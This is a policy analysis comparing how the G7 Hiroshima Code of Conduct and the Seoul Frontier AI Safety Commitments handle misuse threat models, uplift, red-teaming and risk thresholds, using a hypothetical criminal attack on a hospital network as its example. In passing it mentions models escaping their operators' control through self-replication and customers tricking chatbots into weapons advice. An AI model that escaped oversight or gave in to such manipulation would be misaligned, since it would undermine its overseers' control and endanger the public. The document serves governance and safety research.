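# Risk identification duties in the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

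## The two instruments and what a threat model contains

The Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct (the Hiroshima Code) and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) are voluntary international instruments on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large industrial democracies and the European Union, issued the Hiroshima Code on 30 October 2023. Sixteen companies made the Seoul Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Under both instruments, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, should look for serious risks before releasing a system.

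Many of those risks come from misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as opposed to an accident or a system acting against its users' wishes. A developer can meet a duty to look for misuse by writing "cyberattacks" on a list. It can also develop a threat model, which identifies the attackers who might use the system, their targets, the point in an attack at which the system would help them, and a test that would reveal that help.

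### Origins and signatories

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima process at their summit there in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading fast. Their communiqué of 20 May, reproduced in part in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023), gave ministers until the end of the year to discuss the subject, with the OECD taking part. The process produced a set of guiding principles and the more detailed *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders called on developers to commit to applying the Code. Its eleven actions begin with the duty to identify risks and include testing before release, marking AI-generated content and directing AI at problems such as climate change.

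The Seoul Commitments came out of a separate series of meetings. The United Kingdom held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the next one with South Korea six months later. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) presents the new pledges as building on Bletchley and earlier undertakings, including the Hiroshima Code. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework is a policy that states which severe risks the company tracks, where its thresholds lie and what it does when a model reaches one.

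The Seoul commitments now have twenty signatories. The UK government's official publication page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records one round of additions, on 7 February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named the four new signatories that day.

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google/Google DeepMind, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
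| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Two notable Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have not signed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites both for freely downloadable models that matched or beat leading closed models on some benchmarks.

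### What "voluntary" means here

The G7 describes the Hiroshima Code as "voluntary guidance", for use while governments work on more lasting rules. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse it, but the text contains no endorsement procedure or list of endorsers. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), published the day the Code was released, contrasted it with the legally binding AI Act that the EU was then negotiating and said the first signatories would be named soon.

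The G7 also postponed oversight, promising only to develop proposals for monitoring tools. G7 ministers took up that promise in March 2024, and the OECD opened a public questionnaire in February 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). By 4 May 2026, about 25 organisations had published answers, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a web page of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The same page gives a figure of 66 countries and regions for the process's "Friends Group", but those members are governments, so the figure doesn't show how many developers apply the Code.

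Companies are easier to hold to the Seoul Commitments than to the Hiroshima Code, because anyone can compare a named signatory with its promise. But neither instrument has an enforcement body to inspect developers, rule on breaches or impose penalties. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the research non-profit METR, listed safety frameworks from twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories as of December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Of the other eight, six had published none, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. An earlier pledge was also largely unmet by the spring of 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to government testing before release had yet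 to give the access they promised.

Supporters of the commitments were open about this limit. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed them in the UK press release but added that regulation would have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the more modest benefit of helping the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now legally require developers to document or disclose how they manage risk. Zhang observes, however, that governments have so far mostly required transparency and have seldom prescribed specific technical measures against misuse.

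### Uplift, safeguards and red-teaming

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than with the other means already available, such as search engines, textbooks, hired experts or older models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) turns the idea into a quantity. Its method combines the judgement of experts with the results of capability tests to estimate the harm to expect in a year, once with the AI assistant available and once without it:

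uplift = (annual risk with the assistant) − (annual risk without it)

The assistant in this formula already has its safeguards in place. A safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse, limiting who has access, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft. Safeguards reduce uplift by making help harder to get. If tricking the assistant into answering takes more time than the answer would save, the assistant is of little use for that purpose.

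In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses. A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs a set of tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes using capability evaluations to establish whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and red-teaming to establish whether the safeguards are sufficient. Both methods require the developer to know beforehand what kind of attack it is worried about.

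### The seven parts of a threat model

The term "threat model" does not appear in the Hiroshima Code. The practice is familiar from computer security, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, adapts it to AI. Under the draft, a developer writes a "threat profile" for each way in which someone might misuse a model, assesses the risk of each profile, and then picks tests to match. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, add a specific class of target when they turn a threat model into a concrete scenario. Taken together, the two accounts yield seven parts:

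1. The actor and its resources. Zhang separates six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon.
2. The target and the harm: whom or what the actor attacks, and what damage results.
3. The steps to the harm: the whole chain of tasks between the intention and the damage, including physical tasks in which a model may be no help at all.
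4. The step at which the AI system helps. Gekker and colleagues give priority to steps that hold attackers up, that are the most difficult, or that would let an attack grow in scale.
5. The uplift over other means, including AI models that are already in circulation.
6. Likelihood and severity: how probable the harm is, given the number of willing actors and the defences in place, and how bad it would be.
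7. The evidence that would show the danger is present: a test, and a result that counts as a warning. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on that result while they design the test, so that nobody has to argue about it once the scores are in.

Zhang finds that developers routinely leave the first part, their assumptions about the attacker, unstated or state it inconsistently. For the fifth part, two developers can compare their estimates of uplift only if they start from the same baseline, and a shared baseline is hard to establish. The baseline also changes, because each capable model that anyone can download becomes one of the "other means". The uplift from the next model may therefore look small even while the total danger grows.

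### An attack on a hospital network

Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a regional hospital network. The actor (part 1) is a handful of competent programmers with a modest budget, a few months to spend and no experience of hospital systems. The target is the network's patient records and scheduling, and the harm (part 2) extends well beyond the ransom to cancelled operations and delayed emergency care. The group has to get in, reach the important systems without raising an alarm, disable them and collect the money (part 3). A language model could help with much of this, and its help would matter most in moving through an unfamiliar network unnoticed (part 4), because the group lacks that skill but can already program and can pay others for a way in.

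The uplift (5) is the difference between what the group could do with the new model and what it could do with existing tools, a hired specialist or an older model. Likelihood and severity (6) depend on how many such groups exist, how often they succeed today, and how well the hospitals could keep working from backups and paper records. To gather evidence (7), a developer could build a mock hospital network with ordinary security monitoring, recruit people whose skills resemble the group's, and give half of them the model. If those with the model got through undetected far more often than the rest, by a margin the developer had fixed in advance, the danger would be present.

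The opposite result would be reassuring but less conclusive, because the volunteers might have had too little time or a real gang might be more persistent. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that developers may be unable to reproduce a malicious actor's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and that a fully realistic simulation can be too dangerous or unethical to run.

The right test depends on who the attacker is. Gekker and colleagues consider attackers who are software developers employed at a critical infrastructure facility. These attackers already know the system, so a model that is good at researching the target from outside gives them little help. Gekker and colleagues therefore choose to measure a model's ability to move inside the network, and they set the danger threshold at evading standard security software. A state intelligence service might already have staff with that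 skill and gain more from a model that let it attack many hospitals at once. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accordingly treats a criminal organisation and a nation state as separate threat profiles, even when both would use the same model capability.

### Why a category label is not enough

The label "cyber risk" specifies none of the seven parts, and a team with only that label will probably choose its tests by convenience. A common choice is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to exploit a software flaw to recover hidden text. Gekker and colleagues show how hard the score can be to interpret. The model may be reciting a solution if the exercise was in its training data, or it may find one online if it can search the internet. Cutting off internet access prevents the search but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online.

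Deciding which of these conditions is right requires a threat model. An already published flaw would be enough for the hospital group, so a test for that case should allow searching. The same test would measure the wrong skill for a state looking for undiscovered flaws.

A general score can overstate or understate risk. A model may score well overall because it is strong at things attackers can already do, which raises a false alarm. It may also score poorly overall but be good at the single step that has been holding attackers back. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) gives an example of a false alarm. Models write persuasive text, which suggests a large effect on phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but the likely effect is smaller than capability scores imply once the paper accounts for who does the phishing and how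 often they would misuse AI for it. An undetected danger reaches the public, while a false alarm keeps a useful model from people who would benefit.

General-purpose systems have more uses than any team can foresee, so a developer that tests only for the attacks in its threat models will miss others. Gekker and colleagues concede that developers often can't produce a complete set of threat models, and recommend refining an initial set over time. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to record why they judge their list of threat profiles adequate and how they will extend it. It also encourages them to share the profiles with other companies and the public, except for classified or highly sensitive details. Because developers may withhold such details, a published document without a threat model is weak evidence that the developer has none, but outsiders can't check one that stays private.

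## What the Hiroshima Code asks developers to look for

Under Action 1, the Hiroshima Code's main duty on risk, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate the risks of an advanced AI system across its lifecycle, from design to use. The duty covers deliberate misuse as well as accidental risks. The G7 attached a list of seven risks for developers to consider when they design tests. The list includes useful parts of a threat model, such as the stages of a cyberattack, but does not specify how likely or severe a risk must be before developers should act on it.

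### Testing under Action 1

Identifying a risk means noticing that a model could, for example, help someone break into a network. Evaluating it means working out how much the model would help and how much damage could follow, and mitigating it means reducing the danger. Most of Action 1 concerns testing. Developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones and use several methods, though the G7 names only red-teaming. The G7 doesn't explain what makes a tester independent or say how much access testers should have. A contractor paid by the developer and a government institute could both qualify.

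Tests should take place in secure environments. The G7 gives no reason, but an obvious one is that testing whether a model can write working attack code may produce such code. Developers should also test at several checkpoints, especially before release. Repeated testing matters because a model's abilities change during training and again when the developer connects it to a web browser or other tools. Developers decide how many other checkpoints to use and when.

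Action 1 also calls for traceability. The OECD's web page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* describes this as keeping records about data, such as where they came from and how the developer cleaned them, but not necessarily the data themselves. The G7 extends the idea to processes and decisions during development, and asks developers to regularly update technical documentation. After an attack, such records could help an investigator work out what the developer had known about its model.

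The G7 dropped one safeguard against misuse during drafting. Its *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* called for safeguards on training data "which could result in harmful model capabilities". A developer might, for instance, leave out detailed papers on making viruses more dangerous. The corresponding part of the final Code, Action 11, covers data quality, bias, privacy and intellectual property. Developers can still filter their data to mitigate risks under Action 1, but the G7 no longer mentions it.

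### What counts as an unreasonable risk

The Code asks developers to test their systems and mitigate risks so that the systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The G7 doesn't define the phrase, but it says the Code builds on the OECD's AI principles, which contain a fuller version. Under the current wording of Principle 1.4 in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), systems should pose no unreasonable safety or security risks in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse" or other adverse conditions.

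The G7 left out the reference to foreseeability, probably because it took that limit for granted. Read literally, the text would make developers answer even for misuse that nobody could have predicted, which no developer could manage. If the limit applies, developers need a method for finding out which misuse is foreseeable, such as threat modelling.

The OECD argues on its explanatory page that consumer protection law and similar fields already identify unreasonable safety risks, and that governments must decide how far those rules apply to AI. The analogy with consumer products fits a kettle that burns its owner better than a criminal group that uses a model to extort money from a hospital network. In the hospital case, the patients harmed never bought or used the model, a criminal rather than the developer directly causes the harm, and the same model may help the hospital's own security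 staff.

Judging whether a risk is reasonable usually involves weighing the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it and the benefits at stake. The Code contains no scale for any of these, so two developers could both read it correctly and still reach opposite conclusions from the same test result. Under the Seoul Commitments, by contrast, each company should state beforehand which risks it would consider intolerable.

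### The seven risks

Much of the list comes from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), a set of voluntary commitments whose signatories promised to test for weapons risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication and societal risks. The G7 kept much of the wording but added references to nuclear weapons, non-state actors, critical infrastructure and the training of other models. It also added two items, one on democratic values and one on chain reactions of harm.

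The Hiroshima Code also made the promise weaker and broader. The American signatories promised to give these risks "significant attention", but only in models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under the Code, organisations "commit to devote attention" to the risks "as appropriate", and it covers the "most advanced" systems, a term it does not define. "Commit" is firmer than the "should" used in most of the Code. Because the sentence concerns the design of tests, a developer that only mentions a risk in a policy document has arguably not done enough.

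The table sets out what each item supplies for the first four parts of a threat model.

| Risk | Actor | Target or harm | Steps to the harm | How AI would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Non-state actors, among others | Weapons, with no victims or scale | Development, design, acquisition, use | Lowers barriers to entry |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Not stated | Not stated | Finding flaws, exploiting them, operational use | Enables these steps |
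| Health and safety | Not stated | Physical systems, critical infrastructure | Not stated | Interacts with other systems, uses tools |
| Self-replication | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Copies itself, trains other models |
| Societal and individual harms | Not stated | Bias, discrimination, breaches of law | Not stated | Not stated |
| Democratic values and human rights | Not stated | Disinformation, loss of privacy | Not stated | Facilitates disinformation |
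| Chain reactions | Not stated | Up to a whole city, field of activity or community | One event sets off others | Not stated |

The weapons item is the most detailed, but a developer still has to decide which barrier to study. Obtaining fissile material is a large obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, and a language model can do little to help with that. For a biological weapon, the obstacle may be laboratory skill, and a model that can explain why an experiment failed might help a good deal. "Non-state actors" is also a broad category, including both a lone amateur and a wealthy group with trained chemists, who would need very different help.

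The cyber item divides an attack into stages, which makes it easier to turn into tests. The hospital group's main difficulty, moving through an unfamiliar network unnoticed, would presumably fall under operational use. The cyber item is also the only one with a proviso, in which the G7 notes that such capabilities could have useful defensive applications and "might be appropriate to include in a system". Finding a software flaw is the first step in both exploiting and repairing it, so a developer can't decide whether to remove this ability just by discovering that its model has it. The developer would need to compare how much the ability helps attackers and defenders, including how fast defenders can make repairs, and the Code offers no method for this.

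The health and safety item could describe either an attack or an accident, and a developer that considers only one will leave out tests needed for the other. Suppose a model can operate a water company's pumps. The developer should test whether the model obeys an attacker's order to shut them down and succeeds, and also how reliably it carries out ordinary instructions, since it could cause harm by mistake.

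Self-replication is an ability, and the G7 doesn't explain what harm would follow from it. People who worry about it mostly imagine a model escaping its operators' control, though a criminal could also deliberately set a model to copy itself. Training other models is even harder to interpret as a danger, because developers routinely use one model to help train another.

The harms listed under the two items on society and democracy include disinformation, which usually involves an attacker, and bias and discrimination, which seldom do. A developer that wants to measure how much a model contributes to disinformation has to choose which attacker to consider, because a foreign intelligence service, a political campaign and a teenager differ in their money, their audience and the amount of text they need. The code has no separate item for everyday crimes such as fraud and the production of sexual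 abuse imagery, but a developer could include them as breaches of "applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that covers almost any offence.

The chain-reaction item doesn't mention AI. It comes closest to a measure of severity, because the effects could reach "up to" an entire city, field of activity or community. But "up to" sets a maximum, so developers can't use it to decide how severe a risk must be before it falls under the item.

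None of the seven items includes a likelihood, a severity cut-off, a baseline for uplift or a test result that would count as a warning. "Lower barriers" implies a comparison, but the G7 doesn't specify whether to compare the model with a search engine, a textbook or last year's model. In the hospital case, that choice could decide the result of the assessment, because a new model might add a great deal to what the group's programmers can do alone but almost nothing to what they could do with a hired specialist. A developer could report either comparison and remain within the wording of Action 1.

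### After release: Actions 2 and 4

Under Action 2, developers should monitor released systems for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and respond to what they find. Monitoring can show who is trying to misuse a system and how often, two parts of a threat model that are hard to learn in a laboratory. If several accounts ask for help attacking hospital networks, for example, the company has evidence that such attackers exist. The G7 also suggests bounties, contests and prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses, and asks for reporting channels that many kinds of people can use.

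The G7 doesn't ask developers to use what they learn from monitoring a model after release to revise their pre-release tests, although that would be the natural use of the information. Monitoring also depends on seeing how people use a model, which a company can do if it runs the model on its own servers but mostly can't if it lets anyone download the weights. The Code has no separate provision for downloadable models.

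Action 4 covers sharing information with other developers, governments, civil society and academia, including evaluation reports and information on security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Evaluation reports are a valuable addition to the earlier draft, because developers that exchange them can discover that they have measured uplift against different baselines. Action 4 also encourages developers to adopt shared standards, which could include a common baseline. But they need share information only "as appropriate", and their reporting should protect intellectual property.

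The G7 text refers to attempts "by AI actors" to circumvent safeguards, while the White House text did not specify who makes the attempts. The OECD recommendation defines AI actors as people and organisations with an active role in a system's lifecycle, including those that deploy or operate it. It is unclear whether this includes an anonymous customer who tricks a chatbot into giving weapons advice. A sensible developer would count such customers, since safeguards exist largely because of them.

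### Uses that are "not acceptable"

The Code's strongest language is in its preamble. Organisations should not build or release advanced systems in ways that weaken democracy, seriously harm people or communities, help terrorists, "promote criminal misuse" or create "substantial risks" to human rights, safety or security. The G7 calls such conduct "not acceptable". The passage adds terrorists and criminals to the actors developers should consider. It also limits what developers may do, whereas Action 1 mostly describes a process.

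The strictness of the limit depends on its verb. The G7 draft ruled out systems that "enable criminal misuse". The final *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* kept "enable", but the Code uses "promote". Almost any capable model enables some crime, since a fraudster can use a good translator to write to victims abroad. "Promote" suggests encouragement, which few developers would ever offer. A useful limit would lie somewhere between the two and depend on how much the model helps. G7 leaders welcomed the Principles and the Code on the same day without explaining the difference, so it may be a drafting accident.

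In another change, which looks more deliberate, the Code rejects certain ways of developing or deploying systems, whereas the draft rejected certain systems outright. A powerful model might therefore be acceptable only with strong safeguards, which fits the Code's emphasis on mitigation. The preamble also introduces a second undefined standard, "substantial" risk, and the G7 doesn't explain how it relates to the "unreasonable" risk in Action 1.

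### How much is left to developers and governments

Throughout the Code, "as appropriate" lets a developer decide which of the seven risks to examine, and the "risk-based approach" lets it match its effort to the size of the risk. Both qualifiers have a good purpose, since a company that makes an image generator shouldn't have to study radiological weapons. But a developer has to know roughly how large a risk is before it can decide how much effort to put into measuring it. A low-effort preliminary test for every item would solve this problem, and the Code doesn't require one. It also doesn't require a developer to explain why it left a risk out, whereas the U.S. AI Safety Institute, in its draft guideline, asks for reasons why a list of threat profiles is adequate.

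Governments have similar freedom, because the G7 lets each jurisdiction take its own approach. Japan has built the Hiroshima principles into its voluntary AI guidelines for business. The EU has included the list of risks in the preamble of a binding law, the AI Act. The passage, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, attributes the list to "international approaches" and follows the Code almost word for word, even omitting the same comma between "design" and "acquisition".

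EU legislators changed the list by putting intentional misuse and loss of control first and removing the mention of non-state actors and the proviso about defensive cyber uses. They also named conditions that affect the size of a risk, including a model's reach, its access to tools, how its developer releases it and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. A developer could use these conditions to estimate likelihood, for which the Code offers no starting point.

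### The case for breadth and the case against it

The legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, make the best case for a general text. They compared the Code with the rules and guidance of Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States and found a large overlap. A common reference point could spare companies from meeting the same demand in several forms. Although the Code is not law, companies can refer to it in contracts, courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for a harm, and legislators can borrow from it, as the EU's did.

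The code's breadth also lets very different organisations take part. According to CAIDP, the 17 organisations that published the first reports on their practices in April 2025 included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as Fayston Preparatory School. The OECD (2026) designed the second version of its questionnaire with small and medium-sized enterprises particularly in mind. Few organisations of that size could run a controlled experiment on weapons uplift, so requiring one would keep most of them from taking part.

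The drawback is that a developer can comply by working through the list of risks. Suppose one company gives its model a chemistry exam and a standard hacking exercise, while another builds a mock hospital network and compares how attackers perform with and without the model. Both have devoted attention to the listed risks in designing their tests, but the second has learned far more about the danger. The only part of the Code that favors the second company's approach is the vague provision that effort be "commensurate to the risks".

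Habuka and Socol de la Osa accept much of this criticism. They write that the Code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility", and they propose a glossary of agreed terms, standard formats for reporting incidents and a longer list of typical risks. They also want a framework that sorts systems by their potential for harm, perhaps modelled on the EU's categories. The framework would help more than the longer list because it would at least give developers a common idea of severity. Many of the risks they suggest adding, such as false outputs, copyright infringement and job losses, have little to do with deliberate attacks, and adding them would not clarify the actor, the baseline or the warning sign.

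In a June 2025 statement to the G7, CAIDP argued that voluntary commitments like the Code can't provide the legal clarity that human rights protection needs, and urged governments to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable policies. Enforcement would deal with developers that ignore the Code but do less about those that follow it superficially, because a legal duty to devote attention "as appropriate" would be just as easy to satisfy with a list of headings.

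The G7 could revise the Code to be more demanding but just as broad by asking each developer to name the attackers and baselines it used, rather than choosing them itself, and to give reasons for setting aside any listed risk. A small organisation that trains no models could do this in a few lines. The G7 calls the Code a "living document" and promised to update it as necessary, but CAIDP's timeline, which runs to March 2026, lists no new version.

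## What the Seoul Commitments ask, and how a risk becomes intolerable

The companies that made the Seoul Commitments promised to decide what would make a severe risk intolerable before they have test results, while a developer that follows the Hiroshima Code can wait for its results before deciding whether a risk is reasonable. Under the Commitments, each company should publish its thresholds for intolerable risk, measure its models against them, and hold back any model it can't make safe enough. Because each company chooses its own thresholds, the strength of its promise depends on what it measures and what it assumes about attackers.

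### Assessment, thresholds and the pledge to stop

The first five of the eight commitments deal with risk. They apply only to frontier models and systems, which the UK government's text defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that an earlier definition referred to "today's most advanced models", and that without the word "today's" the frontier moves as models improve. The commitments could therefore stop covering a company's older model even though it remains just as useful to an attacker.

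Under Commitment I, companies promised to assess risks across the AI lifecycle, including before deployment. They promised to assess them before and during training only "as appropriate". An assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards reduce the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse". The G7 did not include this foreseeability limit in the Hiroshima Code. Where appropriate, the assessment should also consider tests by independent evaluators and by the company's home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

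Under Commitment II, companies set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and check whether a model has passed them or is getting close. Monitoring how close a model is matters because abilities can improve sharply from one model to the next, and a company that notices a danger only when a model crosses a threshold has no time left to build safeguards. The thresholds should be chosen with input from trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate, and should fit the international agreements those governments have joined.

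Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give "specific examples" of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. This is the closest either instrument comes to requiring a threat model. A model that lets programmers with no experience of hospitals cross a monitored hospital network undetected would count as a specific example, while "cyber risk" would be too general. Companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which the model is used or other factors. The only condition, given in a footnote, is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

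Under Commitment III, companies describe the mitigations that will keep risks within the thresholds, including changes to a model's behaviour and security for unreleased weights. Commitment IV covers a model that reaches a threshold. The company may continue to develop or deploy the model only if it assesses that the risk left after mitigation would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Because this pledge covers development as well as deployment, a company might have to abandon a model in the middle of training.

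The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for rules of this kind, which require a specified response if a model reaches a capability fixed beforehand. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the pledge to stop "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. The pledge is strong only if the company judges its own safeguards honestly, because nobody else has to agree that the residual risk is low enough. The people making that judgement work for a firm that may already have paid to train the model.

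Under Commitment V, companies agree to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments and to take account of new standards and research. The preamble also lets them change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. Companies need that freedom because methods of measuring risk are immature, but a company whose model is nearing a threshold could use it to move the threshold. The public could at least see the change and ask whether new evidence or a new product had prompted it.

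### What companies may withhold

Commitment VII requires companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

The exception for risk is easy to justify. A full threat model for a biological attack would identify the step at which amateurs usually fail, and publishing it could help them get past that step. The commercial exception is harder to limit, because nearly any test result reveals something about an unreleased product, and the company itself weighs its business interest against the public benefit.

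Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including home governments, though again only "as appropriate". Under Commitment VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking whether the company follows its framework. A company could comply by writing that no outsider took part. Few companies would want to publish that, so the duty may encourage them to involve outsiders.

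### "Severe" has no definition

The Seoul Commitments do not define "severe", and each company's thresholds determine what counts as "intolerable". If two companies tested equally dangerous models, one could release its model while the other stopped, and both would have complied with the commitments.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, shows how broadly the terms can be read. It defines intolerable risk to include severe harm to public safety and human rights, but also inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social values, whether intended or not. An earlier draft covered only malicious uses of advanced capabilities. Raman and colleagues widened the definition after consulting experts, arguing that a narrow focus on catastrophic misuse lets developers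 neglect harms from systems already in use.

The argument is fair, but a pledge to stop works poorly against harms that build up gradually across many products. No single release causes mass discrimination the way one might give a terrorist a missing piece of knowledge. Raman and colleagues partly allow for this. For harms such as misinformation, they suggest restricting particular uses or requiring mitigation, and they reserve a halt in development or deployment mainly for capabilities such as help with weapons.

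### "Unreasonable" and "intolerable" as tests

| | "Unreasonable" in the Hiroshima Code | "Intolerable" in the Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | Each company, with input from trusted actors |
| When | At any time, even after the test results | Before a model reaches the threshold |
| Role of benefits | They can offset a risk in each case | They can influence where the company draws the line |
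| What would count as a breach | Releasing a system that poses an unreasonable risk, with no agreed way to show it | Setting no thresholds, or proceeding when residual risk meets or exceeds them |

The most important difference is that a Seoul signatory should decide which risks are intolerable before it knows whether its model poses them. Under the Hiroshima Code, a developer that discovers its model could help the hospital attackers can still reply that the model's benefits make the risk reasonable. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit fixed in advance makes that motivated reasoning harder.

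How to weigh benefits is more contentious. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify accepting an intolerable risk, and would weigh benefits only against smaller risks. Koessler and colleagues would let large benefits justify a less strict threshold. Their position seems more realistic, because a company that ignored benefits would have little reason to release any capable model. Both groups agree that the threshold should not be open to bargaining once it is set, and this matters most for the Seoul Commitments.

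In the Seoul text, a "breach" occurs when a model passes a threshold. The company can still add safeguards at that point, and it breaks its promise only if it carries on without reducing the risk enough. To detect this, an outsider needs a clear threshold and evidence about the safeguards. Raman and colleagues suggest a good standard of clarity: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

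Many thresholds would fail that standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds them largely qualitative, and observes that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but gives no enforceable number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks whether developers express their risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. It gives 0% to a framework that relies on wording such as "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector", which is so vague that even the company's own staff could hardly tell whether the threshold had been crossed.

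### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. In the hospital case, it might be the ability to guide an inexperienced group through a monitored network undetected. A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity. In the same case, the limit might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that shuts down a hospital network by more than 0.1 percentage points.

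Risk thresholds are common in other dangerous industries. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing it until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

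AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes these as a proxy for risk, since they don't express likelihood and severity directly. They are practical because a company can test what its model does but can only estimate what criminals will do with it. Their weakness, as with the phishing example, is that a model's capability is only one cause of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that many company frameworks don't explicitly link capabilities to their possible real-world effects.

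Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle because they measure what the public cares about. Risk thresholds also put different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, so a company can notice that it is spending heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one. Companies are also free to find cheaper or better safeguards, as long as the risk stays below the limit.

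The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the worst events are rare. The necessary knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about malicious groups and society's weak points. Neither can fill in all seven parts of a threat model alone, so companies have a practical reason to consult their home governments about thresholds.

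A risk threshold also gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes this easy. Koessler and colleagues propose, as one remedy, asking different assessors about different stages of an attack. For a biological weapon, one person might estimate how much the model helps an attacker acquire the material, and another how much it helps them release it. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to make the overall estimate low.

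Even with perfect estimates, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that industries and jurisdictions set the acceptable yearly likelihood of an event killing 1,000 people at levels from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators with decades of accident data differ by a factor of 100,000. AI companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, usually without stating a number.

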